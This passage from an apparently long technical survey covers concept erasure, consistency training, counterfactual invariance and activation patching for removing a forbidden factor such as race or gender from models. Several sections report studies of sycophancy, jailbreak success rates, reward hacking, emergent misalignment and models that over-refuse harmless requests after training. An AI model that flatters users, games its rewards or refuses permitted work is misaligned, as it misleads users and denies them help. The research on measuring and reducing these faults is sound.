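But a decision that is independent of A satisfies demographic parity. The strongest guarantee that erasure can offer is therefore a form of output parity, which we could have required without looking inside the model. Erasure would extend that parity to every decision that anyone later bases on the same activations.

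Perfect erasure also has the faults of demographic parity. It blocks permitted paths as well as forbidden ones. An employer who is allowed to use the test needs a score that averages 0.8 higher in group 1, but a model can't compute such a score from activations that are independent of A. Erasure can also leave a forbidden influence in place. In the flipping model from earlier, X is already independent of A, so a perfect eraser has nothing to remove, even though every decision based on X would reverse if the applicants' groups changed.

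The flipping model is also a counterexample to part of the usual argument for erasure. *LEACE* argues that a model can use a concept only if its activations and outputs contain information about that concept, because causal dependence is a kind of statistical dependence. This assumption is often reasonable, but it fails when effects cancel across the population.

### How much can survive perfect erasure

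An eraser that outputs random numbers removes A perfectly and everything else with it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information an eraser can keep. If Z is the erased version of X and is independent of A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).

The left side is the information that Z retains about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know the group A. An eraser can therefore keep at most that much information about X.

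Suppose the activations have four equally likely values, x₁ and x₂ in group 0 and x₃ and x₄ in group 1. They contain two bits of information, one of which is the group. An eraser can send x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another, which removes the group and keeps the other bit. An eraser can reach the limit this way when each value in one group can be paired with a value in the other that has the same probability within its group. Otherwise perfect erasure is still possible, but the eraser has to assign some values at random, which loses more information. The theory assumes finitely many possible activation vectors, none of which occurs in both groups.

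On synthetic data with matching group distributions, the resulting method reached the limit. On real text embeddings, which are activation vectors that summarise a word or passage, it had to estimate the distributions. There, it leaked less than earlier methods and kept about as much information as other nonlinear ones.

The limit depends only on the amount of information, not its meaning. The eraser could also have paired x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃, which would also be perfect by this measure. But if x₁ and x₃ are weak applicants and x₂ and x₄ are strong ones, this pairing treats strong members of one group like weak members of the other. Choosing the right pairing requires knowing who each person would have been in the other group, which can't be learned from the data.

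### When the task and the factor are associated

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the quantity a model should predict differs between groups, a model whose representations have had group information erased must either predict less well or treat similar people differently.

Let Y be 1 for people who are qualified for a job and 0 for everyone else. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 are qualified. A score that averages 1 for qualified people and 0 for unqualified people, whatever their group, will average 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0. In general, if a linear score treats equally qualified people alike on average, the gap between the groups is

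[P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)] × (g₁ − g₀),

where g₁ and g₀ are the average scores of qualified and unqualified people. Linear guardedness requires this product to be zero. If the groups' qualification rates differ, then g₁ must equal g₀, and the score doesn't separate qualified people from unqualified ones on average. A useful linear score must therefore give equally qualified members of the two groups different average scores.

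For full independence, He and colleagues prove a similar result that applies to scores of any kind. The result is the known conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, applied to activations. A more powerful eraser can't avoid this conflict, because it comes from the goal of independence itself.

Even when the groups' qualification rates are equal, erasure may not hide A from someone who knows Y. For example, if Y and A are independent fair coin flips and the erased activation is Y xor A, the activation is independent of A, but anyone who also knows Y can work out A exactly.

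The main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. A tube means the patient has already had invasive treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. He and colleagues took embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, erased tube status from them, and trained new classifiers on the edited embeddings. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

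| What the classifier predicts | Original | After LEACE | After task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made linear diagnosis much less accurate, mostly in comparisons between patients with both a tube and a pneumothorax and patients with neither. Pneumothorax became harder to detect in treated patients than in untreated ones. Even after erasure, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could often tell who had a tube.

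Two common audits would have missed this. A linear predictor of tube status, trained and tested on the data used for erasure, scored exactly 0.5. An attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable by guessing tube status from the diagnosis alone.

### Erasing within each outcome

The task-conditional LEACE in the last column instead equalises the groups' average activations separately among people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0, and keeps any difference between the groups that follows from their different rates of Y. Fitting it requires labels for both Y and A, but applying the resulting single linear edit requires neither. Its guarantee is a linear counterpart of equalized odds. For the X-rays, it avoided 76% of the accuracy loss that LEACE had caused in the linear classifier, with about the same leakage among patients who shared a diagnosis.

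The same change can preserve the permitted path in the screening example. Suppose the employer has a label Y that accounts for the whole difference in average test scores, so that among people with the same Y, the two groups have the same average Q but still differ in N. Task-conditional erasure then removes N, and every linear score that remains is a multiple of Q. But if Y records ratings from supervisors who mark group 1 down, the edit will keep the effect of their prejudice as if it were a legitimate difference.

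In a second set of experiments, He and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 face photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, with one as the task and the other as the factor to hide, on embeddings from four image models. After LEACE, linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5 at predicting the hidden factor on the data used for erasure, and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on the new faces, so most of the information remained in nonlinear form.

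The task-conditional version helped less on CelebA, where most pairs are only weakly associated. For the most strongly associated third of pairs, it avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused when linear classifiers compared a face with the hidden attribute to one without it. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The task-conditional version also did nothing to stop nonlinear attackers, and its linear guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit it. In the X-ray data, it had to estimate one direction in a 768-dimensional space from only about 100 images that showed a tube but no pneumothorax.

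He and colleagues also tested orthogonalisation, an existing method that subtracts from each embedding the part that the protected attribute predicts, as in our calculation of N − 0.8A. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, orthogonalisation raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited embeddings, making the treatment history it was designed to protect easier to find.

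### Erasing nonlinear traces

Several recent methods try to make the whole distribution of activations the same in each group. Their main test is *Bias in Bios*, a set of about 400,000 online biographies. A model must predict each person's occupation while the method hides their gender. With embeddings from BERT, an older language model, a small neural network can predict gender with 99.4% accuracy and occupation with 80.0%. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

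*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which keeps a chosen number of dimensions and discards the rest. Training selects the dimensions in which the groups' distributions are hardest to tell apart, as measured by a statistic that is zero only when two distributions are identical. The best version applies LEACE first. With 150 dimensions, accuracy fell to 55.9% at predicting gender and 65.5% at predicting occupation. With 50 dimensions, both were 54.1%.

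Gender accuracy that close to guessing doesn't mean the activations were independent of gender. For the 50-dimensional version, Saillenfest and Lemberger also added up the differences between men's and women's rates of being assigned to each occupation. The total fell from 0.57 to 0.29 after erasure. If the activations had been independent of gender, it would have fallen to zero, apart from sampling error.

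*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) penalises nonlinear dependence directly. The penalty, called HSIC, adds up the correlations that a large family of smooth functions can find between the activations and A. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the two are independent. Obliviator alternates between training an encoder to reduce the penalty while keeping useful information, and rearranging the encoder's output so that this information is easier to preserve in the next round. In the paper's tests, A could still be predicted 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance after the best earlier methods were applied, but only at about chance after Obliviator.

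The loss in task performance varied with the model and the data. It was smaller for embeddings from newer language models than for BERT. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off depends partly on how a model represents the two attributes, and not only on how they are linked in the world. The loss grew when they made the data more skewed, for example by taking 80% of happy tweets from one dialect and 80% of sad tweets from the other. They attribute this to a biased estimate of dependence. Based on the proof by He and colleagues, another reason may be that the skew creates an association between the task and the factor.

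*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a conditional autoencoder. An encoder compresses the activations into Z, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original activations from Z and the forbidden factor A. Because the decoder receives A separately, Z doesn't need to contain it, and an HSIC penalty reduces the statistical dependence between Z and A. On BERT embeddings, when accuracy at predicting gender was about 56%, accuracy at predicting occupation was still about 74%. In the same comparison, Obliviator's occupation accuracy was about 56%, or 61% when erasure used occupation labels.

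They also prove that if the decoder rebuilds the activations perfectly and Z is independent of A, then Z keeps as much information as any representation independent of A can, which is the same limit, H(X | A), as before. The proof doesn't show that training will reach this ideal. It also assumes that the activations combine A with other information that is independent of A. That is doubtful for *Bias in Bios*, where some occupations are mostly male and others mostly female, though small departures from the assumption did little harm in simulations. Simai and colleagues say explicitly that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

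Unlike the other erasers, the decoder can also take a person's Z with the other value of A and produce activations for that person as a member of the other group. Simai and colleagues prove that these are the correct counterfactual activations under the same ideal conditions and one further assumption, that any relabelling of the other information's values would change its distribution. A fair coin violates this assumption, because swapping heads and tails leaves its distribution unchanged.

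Suppose the activations record A and the feature X from the earlier coin models. One encoder could keep X, and another could keep A xor X. Both results are independent of A and let the decoder rebuild the activations perfectly. But when we change A, the first decoder leaves X as it was and the second reverses it. Training could produce either autoencoder with a perfect score, yet the two would make different predictions about what would have happened to the same applicant if A had been different.

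## Training a model to compute the same thing with and without the factor

Concept erasure uses only group labels, so it can't determine which person in one group corresponds to which person in the other. Counterfactual pairs provide that match. An engineer creates a pair by changing the forbidden factor in an input, then runs the model on both versions. For example, the engineer can delete a hint from a prompt or replace a name that suggests one race with a name that suggests another.

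Consistency training uses pairs of prompts, one with the forbidden factor and one without, and penalises the model for treating them differently. It needs no correct answers, because the model's own behaviour on one prompt is the target for the other. Most of the research concerns sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever a user suggests. In this case, the clean prompt contains only the question, and the cued prompt adds something like "I believe the answer is B".

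### Outputs, activations, attention and rates

The most direct method is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), introduced by Chua and colleagues. The model first answers the clean prompt, and engineers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to the cued prompt.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, moved the comparison inside the network. Their activation consistency training (ACT) works on the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to. Write h(θ, t, l, p) for the residual stream at token t (a word or word fragment) after layer l, when a model with weights θ reads prompt p. The loss is the average, over layers and tokens, of

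‖h(θ, t, l, cued) − h(θ₀, t, l, clean)‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the weights before training. Training holds the clean run fixed and adjusts only the cued run. If both could move, the network could reach zero loss by computing the same thing for every prompt. The loss covers only the longest stretch of text that both prompts share at the end, because Irpan and colleagues found that training on all positions was less stable.

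Attention heads move information between tokens in a language model. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that token and the earlier ones, and collects information from them in those proportions. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) introduced attention consistency training (AttCT), which penalises differences between the two runs in how each head weights their shared text. The clean run again comes from the original model.

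Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) considers only how often the model gives the answer that the cue suggests. In the version tested by Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, the model answers each question many times with and without the cue. Let p̂ be the share of answers that match the suggestion when the cue is present, and p₀ the share that match it when the cue is absent. Each answer to the cued prompt earns a reward of

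−(p̂ − p₀)(y − p̂),

where y is 1 if the answer matches the suggestion and 0 otherwise. If the cue raises the share from 0.3 to 0.7, an answer that matches earns −0.12 and any other answer earns 0.28. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, then pushes the two rates together.

### What zero loss would prove

If training reduced the ACT loss to exactly zero for one pair, the activations at the last token of the prompt would be the same with and without the cue. The probabilities of the first token of the answer would also be the same, because the model computes them from those activations. The rest of the answer could still differ, because the model can attend to the cue while writing the answer, and the loss does not cover the cue's own activations.

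Irpan and colleagues simulated zero loss by copying the clean run's activations into the cued run at every layer and prompt token (patching). Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. They attribute the other 14% to factual errors or to the model attending to the cue as it wrote its answer.

Zero loss on attention proves less, because the heads can weight the shared text in the same way and still collect different information from it. Zero loss on rates does not constrain the internal computation, and it allows the cue to change how the model chooses among the answers that the cue did not suggest.

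Whichever quantity the training matches, zero loss shows only that this quantity equals its value in the clean run for the pairs and positions in the training data. The clean run may itself rely on a proxy. For example, the screening model, S = Q − N, doesn't use the applicant's name. If two applications differ only in the name, the model's activations are identical and the loss is zero before any training, but the model still deducts a point from anyone who lives in neighbourhood 1.

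Pairs that differ in the neighbourhood would reveal the penalty. Requiring the same score for both versions would force the weight on N to zero and leave the weight on Q unchanged, as an employer who is allowed to use the test needs. What varies within a pair therefore determines which paths the training forbids. If the employer also had to remove the neighbourhood's influence through the test, the two versions would need different test scores, and someone would have to supply the 0.8 from a causal model.

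### Whether training the internals works better

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model. For sycophancy, they trained on multiple-choice questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer, then tested on a different set of questions. The two methods did about equally well, and neither reduced accuracy on ordinary questions.

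They also tested jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in role-play or other text so that the model will not refuse it. On one set of harmful requests, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two test sets, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. It answered 75.5% of these after BCT and 88.3% after ACT. Combining the two methods gave nearly the same results as BCT alone.

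ACT was at best slightly better than BCT, although it tended to have fewer side effects. Irpan and colleagues write that they had wrongly expected training on internals either to be too difficult or to work much better than training on outputs.

Measurements during training suggest why matching activations gave no clear advantage. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the answers to the two prompts more alike while their activations moved further apart. ACT kept the activations close but barely reduced the loss that BCT uses. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer through less similar computations, and a low activation loss doesn't ensure that the full answers match.

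### Four methods on the same data

Gupta and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each of the four methods. The training data were 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. About 80% of the suggestions were wrong. The researchers wrote down their predictions before running the experiments, and 14 of the 27 they scored came true.

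All four methods made the models less likely to follow the cue used in training. The researchers measured this by counting how often a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer to the suggested one, using questions the model answered correctly without a cue. On Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of these errors, while ACT and AttCT removed about half. On Llama, RMCT removed nearly all of them and BCT removed the fewest. The training had a weaker effect on five types of cue that it didn't include, such as a misleading argument or wrongly labelled examples.

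As a control, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on its own answers to clean prompts, without showing it any cues. This achieved two thirds of BCT's improvement on the trained cue, so some of the improvement did not come from the pairs. The same control made Llama follow cues more. RMCT's success on Gemma also came partly from a tendency to answer D. The trained model chose D on 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that usually answers D will seem to resist suggestions of A, B or C.

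The methods' effects also depended on the cue's position. When the cue came first, as in training, every method removed at least 80% of the errors on the test questions. When it came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT removed only 14% to 28%. In a separate test with the cue at the very end of the prompt, those two methods removed less than a tenth, and BCT made Llama more susceptible than before training. RMCT's effect on Llama depended much less on position. Varying the cue's position during BCT extended BCT's effect to cues at the end of the prompt on both models, but on Llama it halved the effect for cues that came first.

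The researchers also looked at how the trained models process a cue. Their earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer. Some attend to the suggested letter, and others pass its influence on to the output. Patching these heads with their values from the clean prompt corrected between 60% and 91% of the trained models' remaining errors, much as it did in the original models. Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. This suggests that consistency training did not disable this circuit and that most of the remaining errors still arise through it.

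For ACT and AttCT, most of the improvement came from layers before the circuit. The researchers copied blocks of attention weights from a trained model into the original one. Copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers, whereas copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. The most likely explanation is that training weakens the cue's effect on the circuit and leaves the circuit itself intact. However, the patching results cover only the errors that remained, most of which involved types of cue absent from training, so they don't show how the model processes a cue that it now resists.

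The rankings might change in other settings, because both models were small and gave single-letter answers, and two of the methods were designed for models that reason in writing first. The dependence on position is harder to dismiss, since it appeared in both models for most of the methods, and earlier evaluations had never moved the trained cue.

### Ignoring too much

A user's suggestion is sometimes right, so Gupta and colleagues tested whether trained models could still benefit from good suggestions. They took questions that a model got wrong without a cue and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the rate fell by about as much for correct suggestions as for wrong ones. Across the four methods, the drop for correct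 suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

This follows from the training objectives, since ignoring the cue minimises all four losses whether or not the cue is right. Two other versions of BCT used targets that took account of whether the suggestion was correct, but neither made the models selective. They mostly weakened the effect for wrong and correct suggestions alike.

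Whether this is a fault depends on the cue. If a rule forbids using race, the model should ignore race even where it would improve the prediction, so race should lose influence equally whether it helps or hurts. A suggestion from a well-informed user is evidence, and a model that ignores it will make avoidable mistakes. But on a question the model would otherwise get wrong, it needs some sign of whether the user is well informed, and a bare "I believe the answer is B" contains none.

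*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) studies excessive invariance in a task where a proof determines the right answer. A network is given points joined by links of different weights and must find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points. Attaching new points through a single link can't change which of the original links belong to the tree, but attaching them through two links can, because the new points may provide a route of lighter links around a heavy original one.

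Researchers trained a type of neural network called a graph transformer to give the same answer with and without a single-link attachment. Across several training objectives, the share of cases where such an attachment wrongly changed the answer fell from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%. But the network also became less responsive to two-link attachments that did change the correct answer. The share of these it responded to fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%.

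Two common checks missed this loss. Accuracy on unedited graphs hardly changed, and the network still responded about 99.5% of the time when the researchers changed the answer by lowering the cost of an original link. The loss showed up only in a test that used the same form of edit as the training. Similarly, engineers who train a hiring model to ignore a sentence about an applicant's background should also test it with a sentence that should matter, such as one about a required licence, put in the same place.

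This trade-off wasn't necessary for the task. Dong and Qin took the network that had no invariance training and ran it separately on each block of the graph, where a block is a part that stays connected if any one point is removed. A single-link attachment leaves the original blocks unchanged, so it cannot change the network's answers for them. Running the network this way eliminated all the wrong changes, and the network still responded to 98.1% of the two-link attachments that changed the correct answer. The method relies on a theorem about which parts of the graph can be processed separately, and no such theorem exists for a CV.

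### When the clean answer is already wrong

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues ensured this in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only requests that the model refused when asked directly. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the assumption fails by training models to have particular faults and then applying seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT.

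ACT and BCT reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by an average of 55 and 49 percentage points respectively. Both reduced emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that develops after training on narrow examples of bad conduct, by about 17 points. But sycophancy rose by 19 points with ACT, which reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. It also rose by 10 points with BCT, though the results varied enough that chance could explain the increase.

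Africa and Mani attribute the difference from earlier results to their models already being sycophantic before consistency training, which meant that the answers used as targets were often sycophantic too. They suggest that erratic faults such as reward hacking tend to disappear when a model trains on its own outputs, while stable habits such as agreeing with the user survive or grow stronger. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) but made almost no difference in the instruction-tuned versions, so the danger may be smaller for finished products.

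### Training without pairs

Engineers often can't create pairs. Swapping a name is easy, but no simple rule can reverse the sentiment of any product review while preserving everything else. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out what ordinary data can offer instead. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′))

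for all values a and a′ of the forbidden factor A, where X(a) is the text as it would have been with A set to a. Nobody observes both texts, but an invariant predictor must also satisfy a statistical condition that training can enforce. Which condition applies depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

Suppose a model predicts a film's star rating from a review and should ignore the film's genre. Here the label causes the text, because the reviewer's opinion shapes what they write. If horror fans give lower ratings than fans of romantic comedies, an invariant predictor will correctly predict lower ratings for horror on average. But among reviews with the same true rating, its predictions should have the same distribution in every genre, a condition called equalized odds. The training penalty should therefore compare predictions across genres separately at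 each true rating.

Now suppose a model predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful and should ignore whether the review is positive. Here the text causes the label. Suppose also that book buyers write more positive reviews and click "helpful" more readily. The parts of a review that its sentiment doesn't affect are then independent of sentiment, so an invariant predictor's output must be independent of sentiment too, which is called demographic parity. Training shouldn't require equal predictions for positive and negative reviews with the same number of votes. Among those reviews, the positive ones are more likely to be about books and to have received some of their votes because book buyers click more readily, so their content will tend to be less helpful and an invariant predictor should give them lower predictions.

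When the association comes from how someone selected the data, equalized odds can be the right condition even if the text causes the label. The two conditions usually conflict, and Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong one may discard useful information or fail to encourage invariance. Engineers face a similar choice between ordinary and task-conditional erasure, and the causal graph gives them a reason to prefer one.

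Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for a model to ignore the factor, as we saw with the flipping model and demographic parity. Veitch and colleagues describe this as a fundamental restriction of observational data.

### Invariance within strata

Between parity for whole groups and invariance for each individual, there are intermediate conditions. Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, call a decision S-stratified invariant if

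P(Ŷ(a) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | S = s)

for all values of a, a′, s and y. Here S is something measured about each person, and Ŷ(a) is the decision they would receive if A were a. If S is the same for everyone, the condition requires only that changing the whole population's A leaves the distribution of decisions unchanged. If S includes all the noise behind a person's decision, nobody's decision may change.

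The flipping model, where the decision is A xor U, passes the weakest version. It fails when S is U, because changing A from 0 to 1 would turn rejection into acceptance for everyone with U = 0. A tester can sometimes check the weaker versions with data. If A is as good as random among people with the same S, and every value of A occurs among them, the condition holds exactly when the decision is independent of A given S. Nobody can record U, so the tester has to use an S that leaves out some of the noise.

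Cotta and Maddison enforce the condition without any training, by changing the input each time someone uses the model. A language model rewrites the text to remove signs of A, then rewrites it again with a randomly chosen value of A. The predictor receives only this final text, and the random value contains no information about the person's real group. The whole process runs several times, and the majority answer becomes the decision.

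This guarantees stratified invariance if the original text and S together reveal A, and if the rewritten text is what the person's text would have been with the new value of A. Cotta and Maddison call the second assumption their strongest, since training data rarely contain both versions of the same text. Compared with an ordinary prompt, their method reduced bias in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model, while the best alternative reduced it in 14. In artificial tasks where they controlled all the noise, including more of it in S generally made individual predictions more invariant, but never completely invariant.

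*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) also leaves the network unchanged but lets the user choose which causal paths to block. For example, a user who wants fictional job applicants can remove the direct effect of sex on salary while keeping its effect through education. The method makes this correction in a statistical model of the population, then has the language model write about the resulting applicants. Its guarantees depend on the causal assumptions in the population model.

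### Matching rewards instead of words

When a language model gives advice, two good answers can use different words, and a prompt that depends on who is asking may have no clean version. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026), written mainly at Meta, therefore compares the quality of the answers to two versions of a prompt.

Developers often improve a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Demir and colleagues studied a method called GRPO, in which the language model writes several answers to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above their average. When they applied it to prompts that mentioned race or gender, the answers became more helpful, but the differences between demographic groups grew.

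To find out why, the researchers gave the reward model identical answers and changed only the race or gender in the prompt. It scored answers about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt described the person as white or male. GRPO cancels a constant preference like this because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave answers a bonus of about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender when they were paired with the prompt the language model had written them for. GRPO does not cancel this bonus, so it rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to each group.

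Response matching, one of the remedies tested, penalises differences in next-word probabilities between the two prompts. Another remedy changes words such as "she" and "he" in an answer to fit each prompt, then averages the answer's rewards under both. Averaging does not directly penalise unequal treatment, since an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 still scores higher than one with 5 and 5.

The remaining two objectives compare average rewards. The simpler one penalises any gap between the average reward for answers to prompt x and the average for answers to its counterpart x′. But the reward model has no common scale across prompts, so a gap may not reflect the answers at all. The improved version compares both sets of answers under the same prompt. If y and y′ are answers to x and x′, and τ swaps the demographic words, it minimises

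½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²,

where r is the reward. Any bonus that the reward model gives to everything under one prompt then cancels out.

Demir and colleagues started from a small Qwen model that they had fine-tuned only on prompts that didn't mention people. This model treated groups similarly but wasn't very helpful. All the objectives raised its general reward about as much as ordinary GRPO did. Three AI judges looked for differences in substance, tone and assumed ability, and for unwanted comments about race or gender. They gave the improved objective the highest scores, though their agreement was only fair. Every remedy slowed the growth of bias, but none kept it at the starting model's level.

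Response matching did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but poorly on open-ended answers. In one example, when asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, the model gave general advice to a user who said they were white but directed a user who said they were Black to Black-led organisations and churches. The next-word probabilities under the two prompts were very close, with an average divergence of 0.005, where zero means identical. Small differences can accumulate over a long answer, so a low consistency loss does not guarantee similar advice.

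Sometimes the answer should differ between groups. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs into 1,737 where the answer should be the same for both groups (cooking instructions, for example), 379 where it should change (a request for notable female or male filmmakers) and 466 where either was acceptable. They then trained models on a mixture that included pairs of the first two kinds, applying the invariance objective only where answers should match and the ordinary reward elsewhere. Answers to requests where race or gender mattered stayed about as good as the starting model's, whereas ordinary GRPO made them worse.

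The separation was incomplete. On multiple-choice questions that required different treatment, models trained with the improved objective did worse than those trained with ordinary GRPO. In yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, the gap between groups grew as much as under ordinary GRPO. The objectives also constrain only what the model writes, so its activations can differ between the two prompts. A model that must tailor some of its answers to a user's race or gender has to keep that information somewhere in its activations.

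## Tracing and fixing causal paths inside the network

When a model has to keep the forbidden factor in its activations, engineers can still try to control where that information goes. They treat the network as a causal graph running from the input through the activations to the decision, and look for the paths through which the factor influences the decision.

We can't observe the same applicant in both groups, but we can run a network again on the same input under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. We know the network's equations and can set any activation to any value.

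### Patching

A basic patching experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the network on the original input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the changed input and save those activations too.
3. Run it on the original input again, but replace the activations of one part with their values from the second run, and let the later layers recompute.

If the third output differs from the first, the patched part can carry some of the change's influence. The third run computes the nested counterfactual from earlier, Y(a′, M(a)), where the mediator M is the patched part, a′ is the value of A in the original input, and a is its value in the changed input. Subtracting the original output gives the indirect effect through M. Running the changed input with M held at its original value, then subtracting the original output, gives the direct effect, which bypasses M. Both effects are differences from the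 original output, so in a nonlinear network they need not add up to the total effect.

Vig and colleagues used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After "The nurse said that", one version gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional increase in this ratio, which is about 93 here.

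In a second test, the researchers patched attention heads on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs. Patching 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as patching all of them. The first six heads they selected were in two neighbouring layers, and patching many of the others slightly reduced the effect.

A large total effect is not by itself evidence of a stereotype, because a model should give "he" a high probability after "the man". Even if the ratio after "nurse" had been exactly 1, which Vig and colleagues consider unbiased, the total effect would have been about 12.

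### Patching one path at a time

Patching a part affects everything downstream of it. To isolate one path, we have to change only the signal from that part to one later part, leaving its signals to the others unchanged. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) did this by freezing the other attention heads at their original values, a technique called path patching. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the technique to any set of paths.

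Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. To change only the path that goes through both layers, we put the changed input c in one place and keep the original input r in the other three:

f₁(f₀(c) + r) + f₀(r) + r.

Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, r is 1 and c is 2. The original output is 12 and the fully changed output is 42, a difference of 30. The formula above gives 28, so the path through both layers has an effect of 16. The other three paths have effects of 7, 2 and 1 when we change them one at a time. The four effects add up to 26, and the remaining 4 appears only when both paths into f₁ change together.

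In this calculation, f₀ takes its changed value on one path and its original value on another. With data about people, a variable that had to take both values was a recanting witness, and we could not determine the effect. In a network, we can compute f₀ twice, once for each value. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the result is the deterministic version of the path-specific effect from causal theory.

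The same procedure reproduces the path-by-path results in the screening example, but only if we give the model the right second application. We took that application from an assumed equation for where each person would have lived. Under a different equation, in which an applicant would have stayed in the same neighbourhood regardless of her group, the effect through the neighbourhood is zero. We can't determine by patching which equation is true.

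Large networks have too many paths to test one by one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an automated search called ACDC, which works backwards from the output, patching each connection and discarding those whose effect is below a threshold. As with proxy detection, many connections could each fall below the threshold but still matter together.

A plausible list of paths can also leave out a lot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard explanation of how a two-layer language model repeats phrases from earlier in a text. The paths in that explanation accounted for 28% of the effect, and a first round of additions raised this to 49%. They warn that averaging can hide large errors on a few inputs, and that errors in opposite directions can cancel if researchers average them before taking absolute values. For rare failures, they suggest measuring the worst case, which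 would also be safer when searching for discrimination.

### Training a network to match a causal model

Patching can also be part of training. In interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, engineers write down how a decision should work and train the network to behave as if it worked that way inside:

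1. Write a causal model of the decision, with its intermediate variables.
2. Align each variable with a chosen group of activations.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. In the causal model, run the base but give one variable the value it has for the source.
4. Make the matching swap in the network, and train it to produce the output that the causal model gave.

If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that matching interventions on the causal model and the network always produce the same output.

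Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden activations,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

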